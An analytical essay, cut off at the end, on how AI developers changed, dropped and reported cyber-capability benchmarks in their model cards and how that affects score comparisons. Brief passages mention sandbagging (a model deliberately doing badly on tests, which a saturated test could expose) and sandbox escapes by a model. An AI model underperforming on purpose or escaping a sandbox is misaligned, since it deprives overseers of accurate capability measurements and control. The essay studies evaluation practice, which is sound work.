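OpenAI published range results again on 6 August 2026, for the revised versions of Sol and Luna. It dropped the Printer Queue and Simple Privilege Escalation scenarios from the table without mentioning it. It also left the range out of the overview of cyber tests at the start of the chapter, as it had in July. A reader who compared only the overviews would conclude that OpenAI had stopped using the range.

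It isn't clear why OpenAI removed Simple Privilege Escalation and Printer Queue. Every model in the GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 tables had passed both, so they no longer separated models, but the same was true of five scenarios that OpenAI kept. OpenAI may have removed Simple Privilege Escalation because it overlapped with a harder scenario, Medium Command and Control, which OpenAI had described for GPT-5.4 as Simple Privilege Escalation layered on top of another task. That wouldn't explain the removal of Printer Queue.

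OpenAI also wrote "n/a" for Sol on Online Retailer without giving a reason. Online Retailer and Simple Privilege Escalation were the two original scenarios from April 2025, so Sol has no result on either of them.

The table below shows how the changing number of scenarios affected the scores. The last column uses only the 12 scenarios that OpenAI ran on Sol.

| Model | Earlier 15-scenario table | August 2026 table | The 12 scenarios run on Sol |
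|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 7 of 15 (47%), four not run | Not listed | 4 of the 8 that it ran |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 8 of 15 (53.3%) | Not listed | 5 of 12 (41.7%) |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 12 of 15 (80%) | 10 of 13 (76.9%) | 9 of 12 (75%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 11 of 15 (73.3%) | 9 of 13 (69.2%) | 8 of 12 (66.7%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 14 of 15 (93.3%) | 12 of 13 (92.3%) | 11 of 12 (91.7%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | Not listed | 10 of 12 (83.3%) | 10 of 12 (83.3%) |
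| GPT-5.6 Luna, August | Not listed | 8 of 13 (61.5%) | 7 of 12 (58.3%) |

GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 all have lower scores in August than before. Each had passed both of the removed scenarios, so each now has two fewer passes and the same number of failures. Scores fell more for models with more failures, by 4.1 points for GPT-5.4 and 1.0 for GPT-5.5. The gap between those two models widened from 20 points to 23, although it still comes from the same three scenarios.

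A shift of that size could change whether a model meets the threshold. GPT-5.4 met OpenAI's range threshold with 73.3%, so the threshold was no higher than that. For example, if it was 70%, GPT-5.4 would have met it on 15 scenarios and missed it on 13, with the same result on each scenario. In August, OpenAI mentioned no threshold for the range. It treated Luna as High even though that model failed five scenarios and fell below the threshold on CVE-Bench, so the range no longer seems to have the same role in the decision.

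### An apparent ten-point fall

GPT-5.5 scored 93.3% in its own card and Sol scored 83.3% in the August update, but the difference is poor evidence that Sol is weaker. On the 12 scenarios that OpenAI ran on both models, GPT-5.5 passed 11 and Sol passed 10. They differ only on Firewall Evasion, which OpenAI's flagship models have alternately passed and failed since GPT-5.3-Codex.

Sol would probably have scored slightly higher if OpenAI had tested it on Online Retailer. Every other model in the August table passed that scenario, including the much weaker Luna. A pass would have brought Sol to 11 of 13, or 84.6%.

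OpenAI treated missing results differently for GPT-5.2 Thinking. It ran only 11 of the 15 scenarios on that model, which passed seven. The published 47% is seven divided by 15, so it counts the four unrun scenarios as failures. OpenAI alerted readers with dashes in the table and a footnote on the figure. Dividing by the number of scenarios run, as OpenAI did for Sol, gives 64%. Under the rule used for GPT-5.2 Thinking, Sol would have 10 of 13, or 76.9%, the same as GPT-5.3-Codex.

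Both choices were reasonable. GPT-5.2-Codex, a close relative of GPT-5.2 Thinking, failed all four scenarios that OpenAI hadn't run on GPT-5.2 Thinking, so 47% is probably more accurate than 64%. Sol's missing scenario was easy, so counting it as a failure would have been misleading. But 47% and 83.3% aren't directly comparable, because the first counts missing scenarios as failures and the second excludes them. On the eight scenarios that OpenAI ran on both models, GPT-5.2 Thinking passed four and Sol passed all eight, a gap of 50 points compared with 36 between the published figures.

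### The series that outsiders can rebuild

Of the 12 scenarios run on Sol, GPT-5.2-Codex passed five, and the next four models in the table passed nine, eight, eleven and ten, respectively. An outsider can count these passes in a few minutes, without running new tests, because OpenAI publishes the results for each scenario.

The names also allow a comparison with 2025. According to OpenAI, GPT-5 solved none of the five scenarios in its card with 30 attempts at each. OpenAI's later table shows that GPT-5.2 Thinking passed all five with 16 attempts at each. GPT-5 had more attempts, so the scoring rule can't explain the improvement. The jump from none to five is also far too large to be the kind of luck that explains ChatGPT agent's single success. OpenAI may have improved the harness in the meantime, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from a better model.

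This method works only if a name still refers to the same task, and the wording of the descriptions is an imperfect guide to whether it does. OpenAI's description of Leaked Token includes an extra sentence for GPT-5.4 and again in August 2026, but not for GPT-5.5. The sentence is identical to the description of Firewall Evasion, so it is almost certainly a copying mistake and not a sign that the task changed.

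More seriously, OpenAI seems to have stopped rerunning older models. All 39 results for GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 in the August table match those in the GPT-5.5 card. Fresh runs would probably have changed at least one or two, given how unstable the borderline scenarios are. If OpenAI copied the old results, any later improvement to the harness benefited only Sol and Luna. The August 2025 reruns had removed that uncertainty for o3 and ChatGPT agent.

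The rebuilt series also shows large changes better than small ones. From GPT-5.3-Codex onwards, the flagship models all passed the same eight of the 12 scenarios and all failed CA/DNS Hijacking, which no listed model has passed. Their ranking therefore depends on the other three scenarios: EDR Evasion, Firewall Evasion and Leaked Token.

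## Anthropic: from Cybench and in-house puzzles to tests on real software

Anthropic has changed its cyber tests more thoroughly than OpenAI has, but most of the changes are easy to see because it usually gives a new test a new name. Between February and September 2026, it replaced every test in the cyber chapter of its system cards. It began the year with capture-the-flag puzzles, and by September it was testing only on flaws in browsers, operating systems and open-source projects.

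| Card | Tests with scores ("new" means first in this table) | Gone since the row above, and Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Cybench; CTFs sorted by type | |
| Sonnet 4.6, February 2026 | Cybench; CTFs sorted by type | Nothing |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Cybench; CyberGym (new); Firefox 147 (new) | CTFs sorted by type: saturated |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 9 June 2026 | CyberGym; Firefox 147; OSS-Fuzz (new); ExploitBench (new) | Cybench: saturated |
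| Sonnet 5, 30 June 2026 | CyberGym; Firefox 147; OSS-Fuzz; ExploitBench | Nothing |
| Opus 5, July 2026 | Firefox 147; OSS-Fuzz; ExploitBench; CyScenarioBench (new); ExploitGym (new) | CyberGym: saturated |
| Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, 1 September 2026 | Firefox 147; OSS-Fuzz; ExploitBench; ExploitGym | CyScenarioBench: no reason given |

Cybench's 40 challenges come from four CTF competitions. In CyberGym, a model has to reproduce a known flaw in an open-source project from a short description. Firefox 147 tests whether a model can turn browser crashes into working exploits, and OSS-Fuzz tests whether it can find flaws with no hint about where they are. ExploitBench and ExploitGym, both public, test whether a model can exploit known flaws. CyScenarioBench, made by Irregular, simulates whole operations.

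Some of these cards cover two models but give cyber scores for only one. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic tested Mythos 5 with its safeguards off and published no cyber scores for Fable 5, whose safeguards pass flagged requests to the older Opus 4.8. The scores therefore measure what the underlying model can do rather than what an ordinary customer can get from it, which Anthropic puts at about the level of Opus 4.8.

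Anthropic also sets no pass mark for these tests. In February it said that its main safety policy had no capability threshold for cyber. By June it was using two tiers from a separate compliance framework. A Tier 1 model helps with known techniques but still needs people to complete large operations, while a Tier 2 model runs operations alone and develops new attacks. Anthropic put both Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 in Tier 1 without saying what score would have put them in Tier 2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the November card, Mowshowitz (2026) makes the same complaint about the biology tests, asking what higher number would have triggered the next threshold. Readers therefore can't tell how much any one Anthropic test counted, whereas when OpenAI drops a test they can at least ask whether a model would have crossed the threshold on it.

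### Two sets of Cybench scores

Anthropic called Cybench saturated in its February card for Opus 4.6, which succeeded in 93% of its attempts. Anthropic ran 37 of the 40 challenges, with 30 attempts at each, and attributed the three omissions to infrastructure and timing. Later that month, it also called the test saturated for Sonnet 4.6, which scored 90%. It still published Cybench results in both cards and again in April. It said it included the test because a common benchmark allows comparison with other developers' models and covers a range of skills.

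By April the scores of the older models had changed.

| Model | Cybench pass@1 in the February cards (37 challenges) | Cybench pass@1 in the April card (35 challenges) |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 0.60 | Not listed |
| Opus 4.5 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Opus 4.6 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Mythos Preview | Not yet released | 1.00 |

Removing two challenges can't explain the whole rise. Suppose Opus 4.5 had failed every attempt at both of them. Its average over the other 35 would then be

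0.79 × 37 / 35 ≈ 0.84

and not 0.89. The same calculation takes Opus 4.6 from 0.93 to 0.98 at most, or 0.99 allowing for rounding, and not to 1.00. Something else must have changed as well. Anthropic may have repaired faulty challenges, improved the harness or swapped some of the tasks, and any of these would have been a reasonable thing to do before a major release.

The April card shows why bridging results are useful. Its comparison of Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview on the same version of the test shows no rise in score. Comparing Opus 4.6's score from its own card with Mythos Preview's from the April card would suggest a rise from 0.93 to 1.00.

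The website AI World mixes the two versions in its history of the benchmark. It says Opus 4.6 reached about 100% given 30 tries, and Mythos later did so on the first attempt. Each statement matches a published score, but in the April figures Opus 4.6 also has a perfect pass@1, so the two models do not differ.

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 10 attempts per challenge, or 350 in total, compared with 30 per challenge for the older models. Even so, a model that failed one attempt in a hundred would have only about a 3% chance of succeeding on all 350. The score of 1.00 is therefore reliable, but it doesn't measure how far Mythos Preview's abilities exceed the test's difficulty.

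Anthropic had stopped running Cybench by the time of the Opus 4.8 card. In June it cited that card and repeated its reason, that the test no longer captured changes in capability. In September it didn't mention Cybench in its cyber chapter.

### The CTFs sorted by type

In February Anthropic also reported CTF results by type of skill. It combined the Cybench challenges with some it had built with outside experts, which it intended to be much harder than the public ones. It counted a challenge as solved if at least one of a model's 30 attempts succeeded. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 got the same results.

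| Type | Challenges in the description | Challenges scored | Solved by each model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web applications | 15 | 13 | 13 |
| Cryptography | 22 | 18 | 16 |
| Attacks on running programs | 9 | 7 | 5 |
| Reverse engineering | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Networks | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 58 | 49 | 45 |

For every type, the number of challenges Anthropic described differs from the number it scored. The three Cybench challenges that Anthropic didn't run can explain at most three of the ten missing from the first four rows. They can't explain the network row, where Anthropic scored more challenges than it described. The most likely explanation is that Anthropic changed the set at some point and kept the old description. Anthropic also listed forensics and miscellaneous challenges in both cards but gave no separate results for either type.

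The total of 45 out of 49 suggests a test close to saturation, and it makes Anthropic's own challenges look easier than they were because it combines them with Cybench's. Both models solved every Cybench challenge at least once in 30 attempts, so the four unsolved challenges, two in cryptography and two in attacks on running programs, must all be ones that Anthropic added. At most 37 of the 49 came from Cybench, so Anthropic added at least 12. If it added exactly 12, the models solved eight of them, or 67%. The share would be higher if it added more.

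The scoring rule also made the test saturate sooner than necessary. A model that succeeds in only 10% of its attempts at a challenge has about a 96% chance of solving it at least once in 30 tries, so pass@30 hardly distinguishes that model from one that never fails. Anthropic had already made the 30 attempts, so publishing the number of successes would have kept the test informative for another model or two without any more runs.

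Anthropic had dropped the sorted CTFs by April. *Section 3*, a summary of the cyber chapter in the Mythos Preview card, describes the model as saturating nearly all existing cyber benchmarks. That is a reasonable ground for dropping the CTFs, but Anthropic had never published separate scores for its own challenges, so outsiders cannot compare Mythos Preview with Opus 4.6 on them.

### CyberGym connects the old tests to the new ones

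Anthropic introduced its new tests before it stopped using the old ones, so some models have scores on both. The table below shows both sets of scores, using the April version of Cybench. A dash means the comparisons described here include no score for that model.

| Model | Cybench | CyberGym | OSS-Fuzz, any crash | Firefox 147, full exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 89% | 51% | – | – |
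| Sonnet 4.6 | 96% | 65% | – | – |
| Opus 4.6 | 100% | 67% | – | – |
| Mythos Preview | 100% | 83.1% | 76.7% | 70.8% |
| Opus 4.8 | – | 78.1% | 61.5% | 8.8% |
| Mythos 5 | – | 83.8% | 80.0% | 88.4% |
| Opus 5 | – | – | 79.4% | 52.4% |
| Mythos 5.1 | – | – | 78.7% | 98.0% |

These figures don't allow a direct comparison between Cybench and Firefox 147 or OSS-Fuzz. Only Mythos Preview has scores on all three, and its Cybench score is perfect, so its ability could be anywhere above the top of that scale. CyberGym links them indirectly. *CyberGym*, a summary of the benchmark and its results on Claude models, lists Opus 4.5 as the oldest of four models tested. Opus 4.5 scored below the maximum on Cybench, so it can be compared on both benchmarks. Three newer models link CyberGym to Firefox 147 and OSS-Fuzz, which outlasted it.

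This connection supports little more than a ranking. Mythos 5 leads Opus 4.8 by 5.7 points on CyberGym, 18.5 points on OSS-Fuzz and almost 80 points on Firefox 147. The three models tested on both CyberGym and Firefox 147 all scored between 78% and 84% on CyberGym, so their results don't show what Opus 4.5, which scored 51% on CyberGym, would have scored on Firefox 147. It would probably have scored close to zero, since Opus 4.8 scored only 8.8%.

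Anthropic still included CyberGym in the Sonnet 5 card at the end of June. In July, Anthropic wrote in the Opus 5 card that it had retired the test "due to saturation". It repeated the notice in September, so readers who missed the July card can still find out what happened. OpenAI, by contrast, explained its new CTF set in one card and cut the explanation from the next.

Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 both scored around 84%. They differ by 0.7 points, or about 11 of the 1,507 tasks, which is well within what chance would produce. Mythos 5 also caused some kind of crash in 99.4% of tasks, so that secondary measure was at its limit. The flat main score could mean that the test was saturated, if most of the roughly 244 unsolved tasks are faulty or impossible, or that the two models are about equally good at this kind of task. OSS-Fuzz fits the second explanation fairly well, because it also put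 them close together.

CyberGym could still have been useful for Opus 5. Anthropic concluded from its other tests that Opus 5 was almost as good as Mythos 5 at finding vulnerabilities but weaker at exploiting them. CyberGym mainly tests whether models can reproduce vulnerabilities, and Mythos 5 had solved about 86 more of its tasks than Opus 4.8. If Opus 5 had scored near Mythos 5's 84%, Anthropic would have had support for its conclusion from a public benchmark, while a score near Opus 4.8's 78% would have been evidence against it.

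### Firefox 147: from 9% to 98% in three months

Anthropic built the Firefox 147 evaluation with Mozilla, the browser's developer. The model receives 50 categories of crash that Opus 4.6 had found in that version of the browser, and must turn one into an exploit that reads a secret file. It works in a cut-down version of the browser's JavaScript engine, without the outer defences that a real attacker would also have to breach. Anthropic runs five trials starting from each category, 250 in all, and gives half marks for partial control.

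The half marks show where the models differ.

| Model | At least partial control | Full exploit | Full exploits as a share of attempts with at least partial control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 172 of 250 | 22 | 13% |
| Opus 5 | 218 of 250 | 131 | 60% |
| Mythos 5 | 225 of 250 | 221 | 98% |

Opus 4.8 usually got partway and then stopped. Most of the difference between 8.8% and 88.4% comes from the last step, so the tenfold rise doesn't show that cyber skill in general rose tenfold. The result still matters because the last step turns a bug into something an attacker can use.

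The 250 attempts are also less varied than 250 separate tasks would be. Anthropic gives the model a category as its starting point, but the model must choose which of the available crashes to pursue. A model that learns to exploit one or two useful crashes might succeed from many starting points. If that happens often, scores would tend to stay low and then jump, much as they did. Anthropic could show whether this happened by publishing the number of distinct flaws behind the successful exploits.

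For the June card, Anthropic tested Mythos 5, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 with the same harness, so those three scores are directly comparable. Comparisons in the later cards are probably a little less reliable. Mythos 5 has 221 full exploits in June, July and September, and fresh runs would be unlikely to give the same count three times. Anthropic seems to have reused the June result, so the harness may have changed between the scores being compared, as with OpenAI's range table.

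Mythos 5.1 produced a full exploit in 245 of 250 attempts on Firefox 147, so the next model can gain at most two percentage points. In September Anthropic didn't call the test saturated, although it had called Cybench saturated at 93% and CyberGym at 84%.

### OSS-Fuzz and a figure that seems to be upside down

The OSS-Fuzz test is named after a Google service that continuously checks open-source projects for crashes. Anthropic selected about 830 entry points from 228 of those projects. The model has to find a flaw in each entry point and exploit it as fully as it can, scoring from 0.2 for a simple memory crash to 1.0 for taking control of the program. Anthropic calls this selection one "iteration" of the test, which suggests that there are others, but the numbers of entry points and projects stayed the same from June to September.

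In June Anthropic reported that Opus 4.8 had scored above zero on 61.5% of targets, but in July it gave the figure as 38.5%. The two figures add up to 100%, so the July one is almost certainly the share of targets on which Opus 4.8 scored zero. A new run on a harder version of the test is a poor explanation, because Mythos 5's results didn't change and Opus 4.8 has a single score of 0.6 in both cards.

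The error makes the next advance look larger than it was. Opus 5 scored above zero on 79.4% of targets, about 18 points more than the older model's 61.5%. Against the July figure for the older model, the gain is 41 points and the score appears to double. A reader who took both numbers from the July card, normally the careful choice, would get the wrong gain. The mistake is visible only because Anthropic had published the same result a month earlier.

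By September, the test no longer distinguished Anthropic's best models by their ability to find flaws. Mythos 5, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 scored above zero on 80.0%, 79.4% and 78.7% of about 830 targets, and differences that small mean very little with that many targets. Anthropic saw "a step up" in exploit development because Mythos 5.1 earned the top score on 17 targets and Mythos 5 on 13. These counts are so small that the gap of four has a standard error of about five and a half, so it could easily be luck. The gap between Mythos 5.1's 17 and Opus 5's four is much harder to attribute to chance.

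The plateau also makes OSS-Fuzz less useful for evaluating the next model, Mythos 5.2. In *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, Kovacs (2026) reported in November that Anthropic described the model as better at discovering vulnerabilities. A small rise above 80% on OSS-Fuzz would be weak evidence for that description, much weaker than improvement on a test that earlier models still often failed.

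### The argument for dropping a saturated test

The case for retiring Cybench is that another perfect score wouldn't show which model is better, and that models can find solutions to its challenges online.

A saturated score can also mislead. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that scores on many of the benchmarks first used to compare Mythos Preview with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were close to the maximum. This made it hard to see that Mythos Preview was much better at developing exploits, which became clear only with newer tests such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym. That is a strong reason to add harder tests quickly, but a weaker one to remove the old tests, since a perfect score labelled "saturated" would have misled few readers.

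Perfect Cybench scores can't show how new models compare with earlier ones, which is the reason defenders give for keeping old tests. Running an old model on a new test would give a better comparison. Opus 4.5 would be a good choice for OSS-Fuzz, where Opus 4.8 scored 61.5% and a weaker model would probably still score well above zero. The same run on Firefox 147 would likely be uninformative. Anthropic therefore lost little ability to compare models when it retired Cybench, though testing one more old model on OSS-Fuzz could have improved the comparison.

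A saturated test is better than a harder one at showing that something has gone wrong. If a new model failed 5% of its attempts on Cybench, 350 attempts would produce about 17 failures where Mythos Preview had none. On a harder test, a drop of five points might just mean a slightly weaker model. On Cybench it would suggest a broken harness, a model refusing tasks, or a model deliberately doing badly. Anthropic looks for that last behaviour, which it calls sandbagging, in its June and September cards. The check would take 350 runs, fewer than the 410 that Anthropic makes on ExploitBench. Keeping CyberGym for this purpose would take more runs, since it has 1,507 tasks.

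Old tests also suit weaker models. Sonnet 5 solved 3.3% of CyScenarioBench and produced no complete exploit on ExploitBench, and scores that low are of little use for comparing small models. Sonnet 4.5 scored 60% on Cybench, so Cybench would still be informative for a new model of roughly that ability. The same is true for models from other developers, and Anthropic used Cybench partly to compare its models with them. A developer could reasonably drop a test for its flagship models and keep it for its smaller ones.

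### Skills that Anthropic no longer tests

Anthropic's replacement tests mostly measure a narrower ability than the tests they replaced, although the argument over saturation depends on a replacement measuring the same ability with room for higher scores. All four tests in the September chapter concern finding or exploiting flaws in software such as browsers, operating-system kernels and open-source projects. None covers attacks on web applications, broken cryptography or movement through a network.

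In February Anthropic had given good reasons for testing those skills. It described web applications as the largest target for cybercrime at scale, and it treated the network challenges as key indicators of catastrophic risk because they came closest to a real operation. Opus 4.6 solved all five network challenges it faced, but by Anthropic's description that part of the set had one easy task, three of medium difficulty and no hard ones. These tasks were too easy for the model to show how it would do against a harder network.

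CyScenarioBench partly filled this gap for one card. It tests whether a model can plan and carry out a multi-stage operation, recover from mistakes and cope with defences that respond. Anthropic ran nine of its challenges in July. Mythos 5 solved 47.0%, Opus 5 33.7% and Opus 4.8 24.4%, so the test separated the models well and left plenty of room for higher scores.

Anthropic dropped it from the September card without comment, and saturation can't be the reason unless Mythos 5.1 had improved enormously in the meantime. The September chapter also has no results from the UK AI Security Institute's cyber ranges, which had appeared in June and July. In the same chapter, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5.1 was "getting closer to Tier 2", the tier for models that can conduct whole operations alone. A test of whole operations would have been the most direct evidence for that judgement, and outsiders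 now have no score to check it against.

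## Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta: numbered versions, thin reports and abandoned suites

When Google DeepMind made its main cyber test harder in 2025, it called the old challenges v1 and the new ones v2, and ran both on the same model. xAI changed its main test between April and July 2026 but didn't mention the old one in its July card. Meta's most recent cyber scores come from the public benchmark that xAI dropped, run under different settings.

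### Google DeepMind before version numbers

Google described its earliest cyber results only in words, so later scores can't be compared with them. *Gemini* (2023), a report on the first Gemini models, states that the strongest models could solve "various entry-level, tactical challenges" but that every model struggled with longer exploration and planning.

Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind then published numbers in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024). They used in-house CTFs, challenges from the training site Hack The Box, and InterCode-CTF, a public set at high-school level. The models performed poorly. According to *Countering Autonomous Cyber Threats* (2024), a thesis on AI in cyber operations, Gemini Ultra 1.0 only just beat an open-source model, Lemur-70B-Chat, on InterCode-CTF.

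The 2024 paper's 29% on InterCode-CTF probably understated what models could do. By that December, *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (2024) reported 95% with straightforward prompting and a simple agent design, and called the test saturated. Some of the 66-point gap may come from different underlying models, so it doesn't measure the effect of the harness alone. The gap is still a good reason not to combine InterCode-CTF scores from different harnesses in one series.

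| Document | Cyber tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 report, December 2023 | Various CTFs | Described in words |
| Paper on the Gemini 1.0 models, 2024 | In-house CTFs, InterCode-CTF, Hack The Box | 29% on InterCode-CTF |
| Results for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 2025 | 50 new challenges | 12 of 50, and none of the 12 hard ones |
| Gemini 2.5 documents, 2025 | Key skills v1, plus other tests that Google DeepMind later retired | 6 of the 12 hard challenges, according to the Gemini 3 Pro report |
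| Gemini 3 Pro report, November 2025 | Key skills v1 and v2 | 11 of the 12 hard v1 challenges, none of the 13 in v2 |

Google DeepMind tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 challenges. These are almost certainly the set it later called v1, since both have 12 hard challenges. The model succeeded in 209 of 1,270 attempts (16%) and solved 24% of the challenges at least once. Google DeepMind counted a challenge as solved if Gemini 3 Pro succeeded at least once, so 24% is the figure to compare with that model's result.

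### Two versions, one model

The benchmark's full name is "key skills", and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists those skills as reconnaissance, developing tools, using tools and staying hidden. Each v1 challenge tests a single bottleneck, such as exploiting a known flaw, while each v2 challenge simulates a whole multi-stage attack. Google DeepMind built v2 because it expected v1 to become inadequate soon, and it was right, since Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard v1 challenges.

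The model solved none of the 13 challenges in v2, and publishing that result was useful because it gives later models a baseline. If the next Gemini model solves four, readers will be able to see the improvement. If Google DeepMind had instead introduced the new challenges one model later, under the heading "hard key skills challenges" with no version number, the same four solves would have looked like a fall from 92% to 31%.

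OpenAI, by contrast, kept the old heading for its set of 63 challenges and left the explanation out of the next card. If the heading had included "v2", that label would still have appeared there.

The two scores can't be used to convert between versions, because one is close to the maximum and the other is at the minimum. Running the Gemini 2.5 models on v2 wouldn't have helped, since they would almost certainly have scored zero as well. The versions also measure somewhat different things, since a model could excel at every isolated task in v1 and still lose track of what it is doing in a long operation.

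Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 hard challenges on v1, and the Gemini 2.5 models solved 6 on the same version. I think the improvement is real, but two details make its size uncertain.

Of the 11 challenges Gemini 3 Pro solved, it solved two through shortcuts the designers hadn't intended. Google DeepMind's experts read the transcripts, judged that the model could probably have solved both in the intended way, and counted them. Without those two, the score would be 9 and the gain would be three challenges instead of five.

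The number of attempts matters more, because one success was enough for credit. Google DeepMind allowed between 10 and 200 attempts, depending on the model and difficulty. A model that succeeds in 2% of its attempts would get credit 18% of the time with 10 attempts and 98% of the time with 200. If Gemini 3 Pro had many more attempts than its predecessors, some of its five-challenge gain came from the extra attempts. The main text of the report gives only the range, so it doesn't show whether this happened.

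### What the alert threshold rested on

Google DeepMind's framework sets "critical capability levels", at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Each level has a lower alert threshold, meant to signal that a model may reach the critical level before the next assessment.

Gemini 2.5 Pro had already reached the alert threshold for cyber. Google reported in *Gemini 2.5* (2025) that it was responding with more frequent testing and faster work on safeguards, and that no model had reached the critical level in the extra tests. In the Gemini 3 Pro report, Google DeepMind wrote that the alert threshold "continues to be met", but also that the rise from 6 to 11 hard challenges solved "takes Gemini 3 Pro above the alert threshold". These statements are inconsistent if six was already enough for an alert, because the rise to 11 would then have started above the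 threshold.

Google DeepMind may have raised the threshold when it revised its framework in September 2025, so that six was no longer enough, or the wording may be loose. The report's main text gives no number for the threshold before or after the revision, so readers can't tell whether Gemini 3 Pro passed the same threshold as Gemini 2.5 Pro or a higher one.

Google DeepMind also narrowed the evidence behind the alert. It said in a footnote that it had retired the other cyber tests from its earlier cards because they "add little signal" beyond key skills. This reason differs from saturation, and it is sensible if the tests rank models in the same order. But the footnote doesn't name the retired tests or give the scores needed to check this. Even if the tests ranked past models in the same order, they may not do so for future models.

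By November, the alert depended on 12 challenges, 11 of which Gemini 3 Pro had solved, and it will probably go off for every later flagship model. The more important judgement, that the model was below the critical level, relied heavily on the preliminary v2 results, along with expert review. The model's 13 failures on v2 are fairly strong but not conclusive evidence, because a model able to solve a fifth of such challenges would still fail all 13 about 5% of the time. Google DeepMind reported only complete solutions for v2, so readers can't tell how far the model got. The company said it hoped to report more later.

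Google publishes in detail only once per model family, which makes the series harder to follow. In its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), Google promised to publish a detailed technical report after the whole 2.5 series became generally available. According to ConductAtlas' *Cyber Alert Threshold Disclosure*, a summary of the Gemini 3.1 Pro model card, that model reached the alert threshold but not the critical level. In July 2026, Google DeepMind listed only the Gemini 3 Pro report on its page for full evaluation results.

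The verdicts may not be comparable over time either. In version 3.1 of its framework, from April 2026, Google DeepMind added "Tracked Capability Levels" for significant risks that appear below the critical levels. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary, supports the new levels because they trigger assessment and safeguards earlier. The same test score could therefore have different consequences before and after April.

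### xAI's three Cybench scores

xAI, which now does business as SpaceXAI, has twice released a major model before its card. Fortune (2025) reported in July 2025 that the company had launched Grok 4 without publishing any safety tests, and the card is from 20 August. A year later Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the launch of Grok 4.5 on 8 July. Forkast pointed out that it came with no model card. The company dated the card 14 July.

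The table covers five of the company's cards. A dash means the card gives no score for the model on that test. WMDP-Cyber is a multiple-choice test of security knowledge.

| Card | Cybench | CyberGym | WMDP-Cyber | Other cyber tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, August 2025 | 43% | – | 79% | – |
| Grok 4.1 Thinking, November 2025 | 39% | – | 84% | – |
| Grok 4.20, April 2026 | 53% | – | 91% | – |
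| Grok 4.5, July 2026 | – | 80.4% | – | HackerBench v0.2 |
| Grok 4.6, August 2026 | – | 79.7% | 90.1% | HackerBench v0.2, CVE-Bench, SecureCodeReview |

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) gives the fullest description of the Cybench set-up. xAI removed the model's safeguards and ran it on the 40 challenges without hints about intermediate steps, using Inspect, open-source testing software from the UK AI Security Institute. It didn't state how many attempts the model had at each challenge.

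xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) lists a score of 39% for the new model and 43% for Grok 4. xAI didn't comment on the drop, and it no longer named the testing software or the number of challenges. The drop may be due to chance. If a model has an even chance of solving each of ten of the 40 challenges and always gets the same result on the rest, its score will typically vary by about four points from one run to the next.

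Grok 4.1's 39% can't come from a single pass through 40 challenges, because solving 15 gives 37.5% and solving 16 gives 40%. Grok 4's 43% (17 of 40) and Grok 4.20's 53% (21 of 40) could. xAI may have averaged several passes for Grok 4.1 or left out some challenges. It may also have averaged several passes for all three models, in which case the settings didn't change.

xAI was much more open about another test in the same card. It had found that its earlier refusal results covered only the English prompts, although the set had six languages. It said so, published corrected results and warned that they were "not directly comparable to previous results". One such sentence in the cyber part would have settled the question about the 39%.

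Five months later, xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) compared the new model's 53% with Grok 4's 43% and left out Grok 4.1's 39% without giving a reason. The card does include Grok 4.1 in an audit of the models' behaviour. The omission makes the latest gain look smaller, at 10 points instead of 14, but it also hides the drop in score from Grok 4 to Grok 4.1.

Customers could also use Grok 4.20 as a team of agents, but xAI ran its dual-use tests, including Cybench, only in single-agent mode. Readers therefore have no cyber score for the multi-agent mode.

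xAI concluded that the model didn't substantially increase cyber risk because it "does not exceed the current frontier of capabilities". On the scores alone, that premise was safe: Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had reached 93% on most of the same challenges in February. But this argument gets weaker as the frontier rises. A model could be well behind the best ones and still be dangerous, and a comparison with competitors can't show whether it is.

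### CyberGym takes Cybench's place

SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) omits both Cybench and WMDP-Cyber without explanation. The main capability test is now CyberGym, which Anthropic retired that same month. Anthropic had dropped Cybench as saturated, but xAI's last published Cybench score was 53%, so the test was still far from saturated for a model like Grok 4.20. It is unclear whether the same would have been true for Grok 4.5.

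The card also introduces HackerBench v0.2, an internal set of CTF-style tasks. With safeguards on, SpaceXAI reports how often models comply with harmful or dual-use requests and how often they refuse harmless ones. These rates don't show how many challenges a model could solve, so they don't fill the gap left by Cybench. The "v0.2" is also less helpful than Google DeepMind's "v2", because none of the earlier cards in the table has a v0.1 to compare it with.

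No Grok model in the table has scores on both Cybench and CyberGym. Grok 4.20's 53% and Grok 4.5's 80.4% come from different benchmarks, so the difference between them can't be read as progress.

Grok 4.20 has no CyberGym score, but Anthropic's results allow a rough guess at the gain between the two Grok models. Opus 4.5 scored 79% to 89% on Cybench, depending on the version, and 51% on CyberGym. Grok 4.20 was much weaker on Cybench, so it would probably have scored below 51% on CyberGym, which would make the gain about 30 points or more. This guess assumes that the two companies' harnesses were roughly equivalent, and the jump from 29% to 95% on InterCode-CTF is a reason to be careful with that assumption.

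### Competitors' scores that moved

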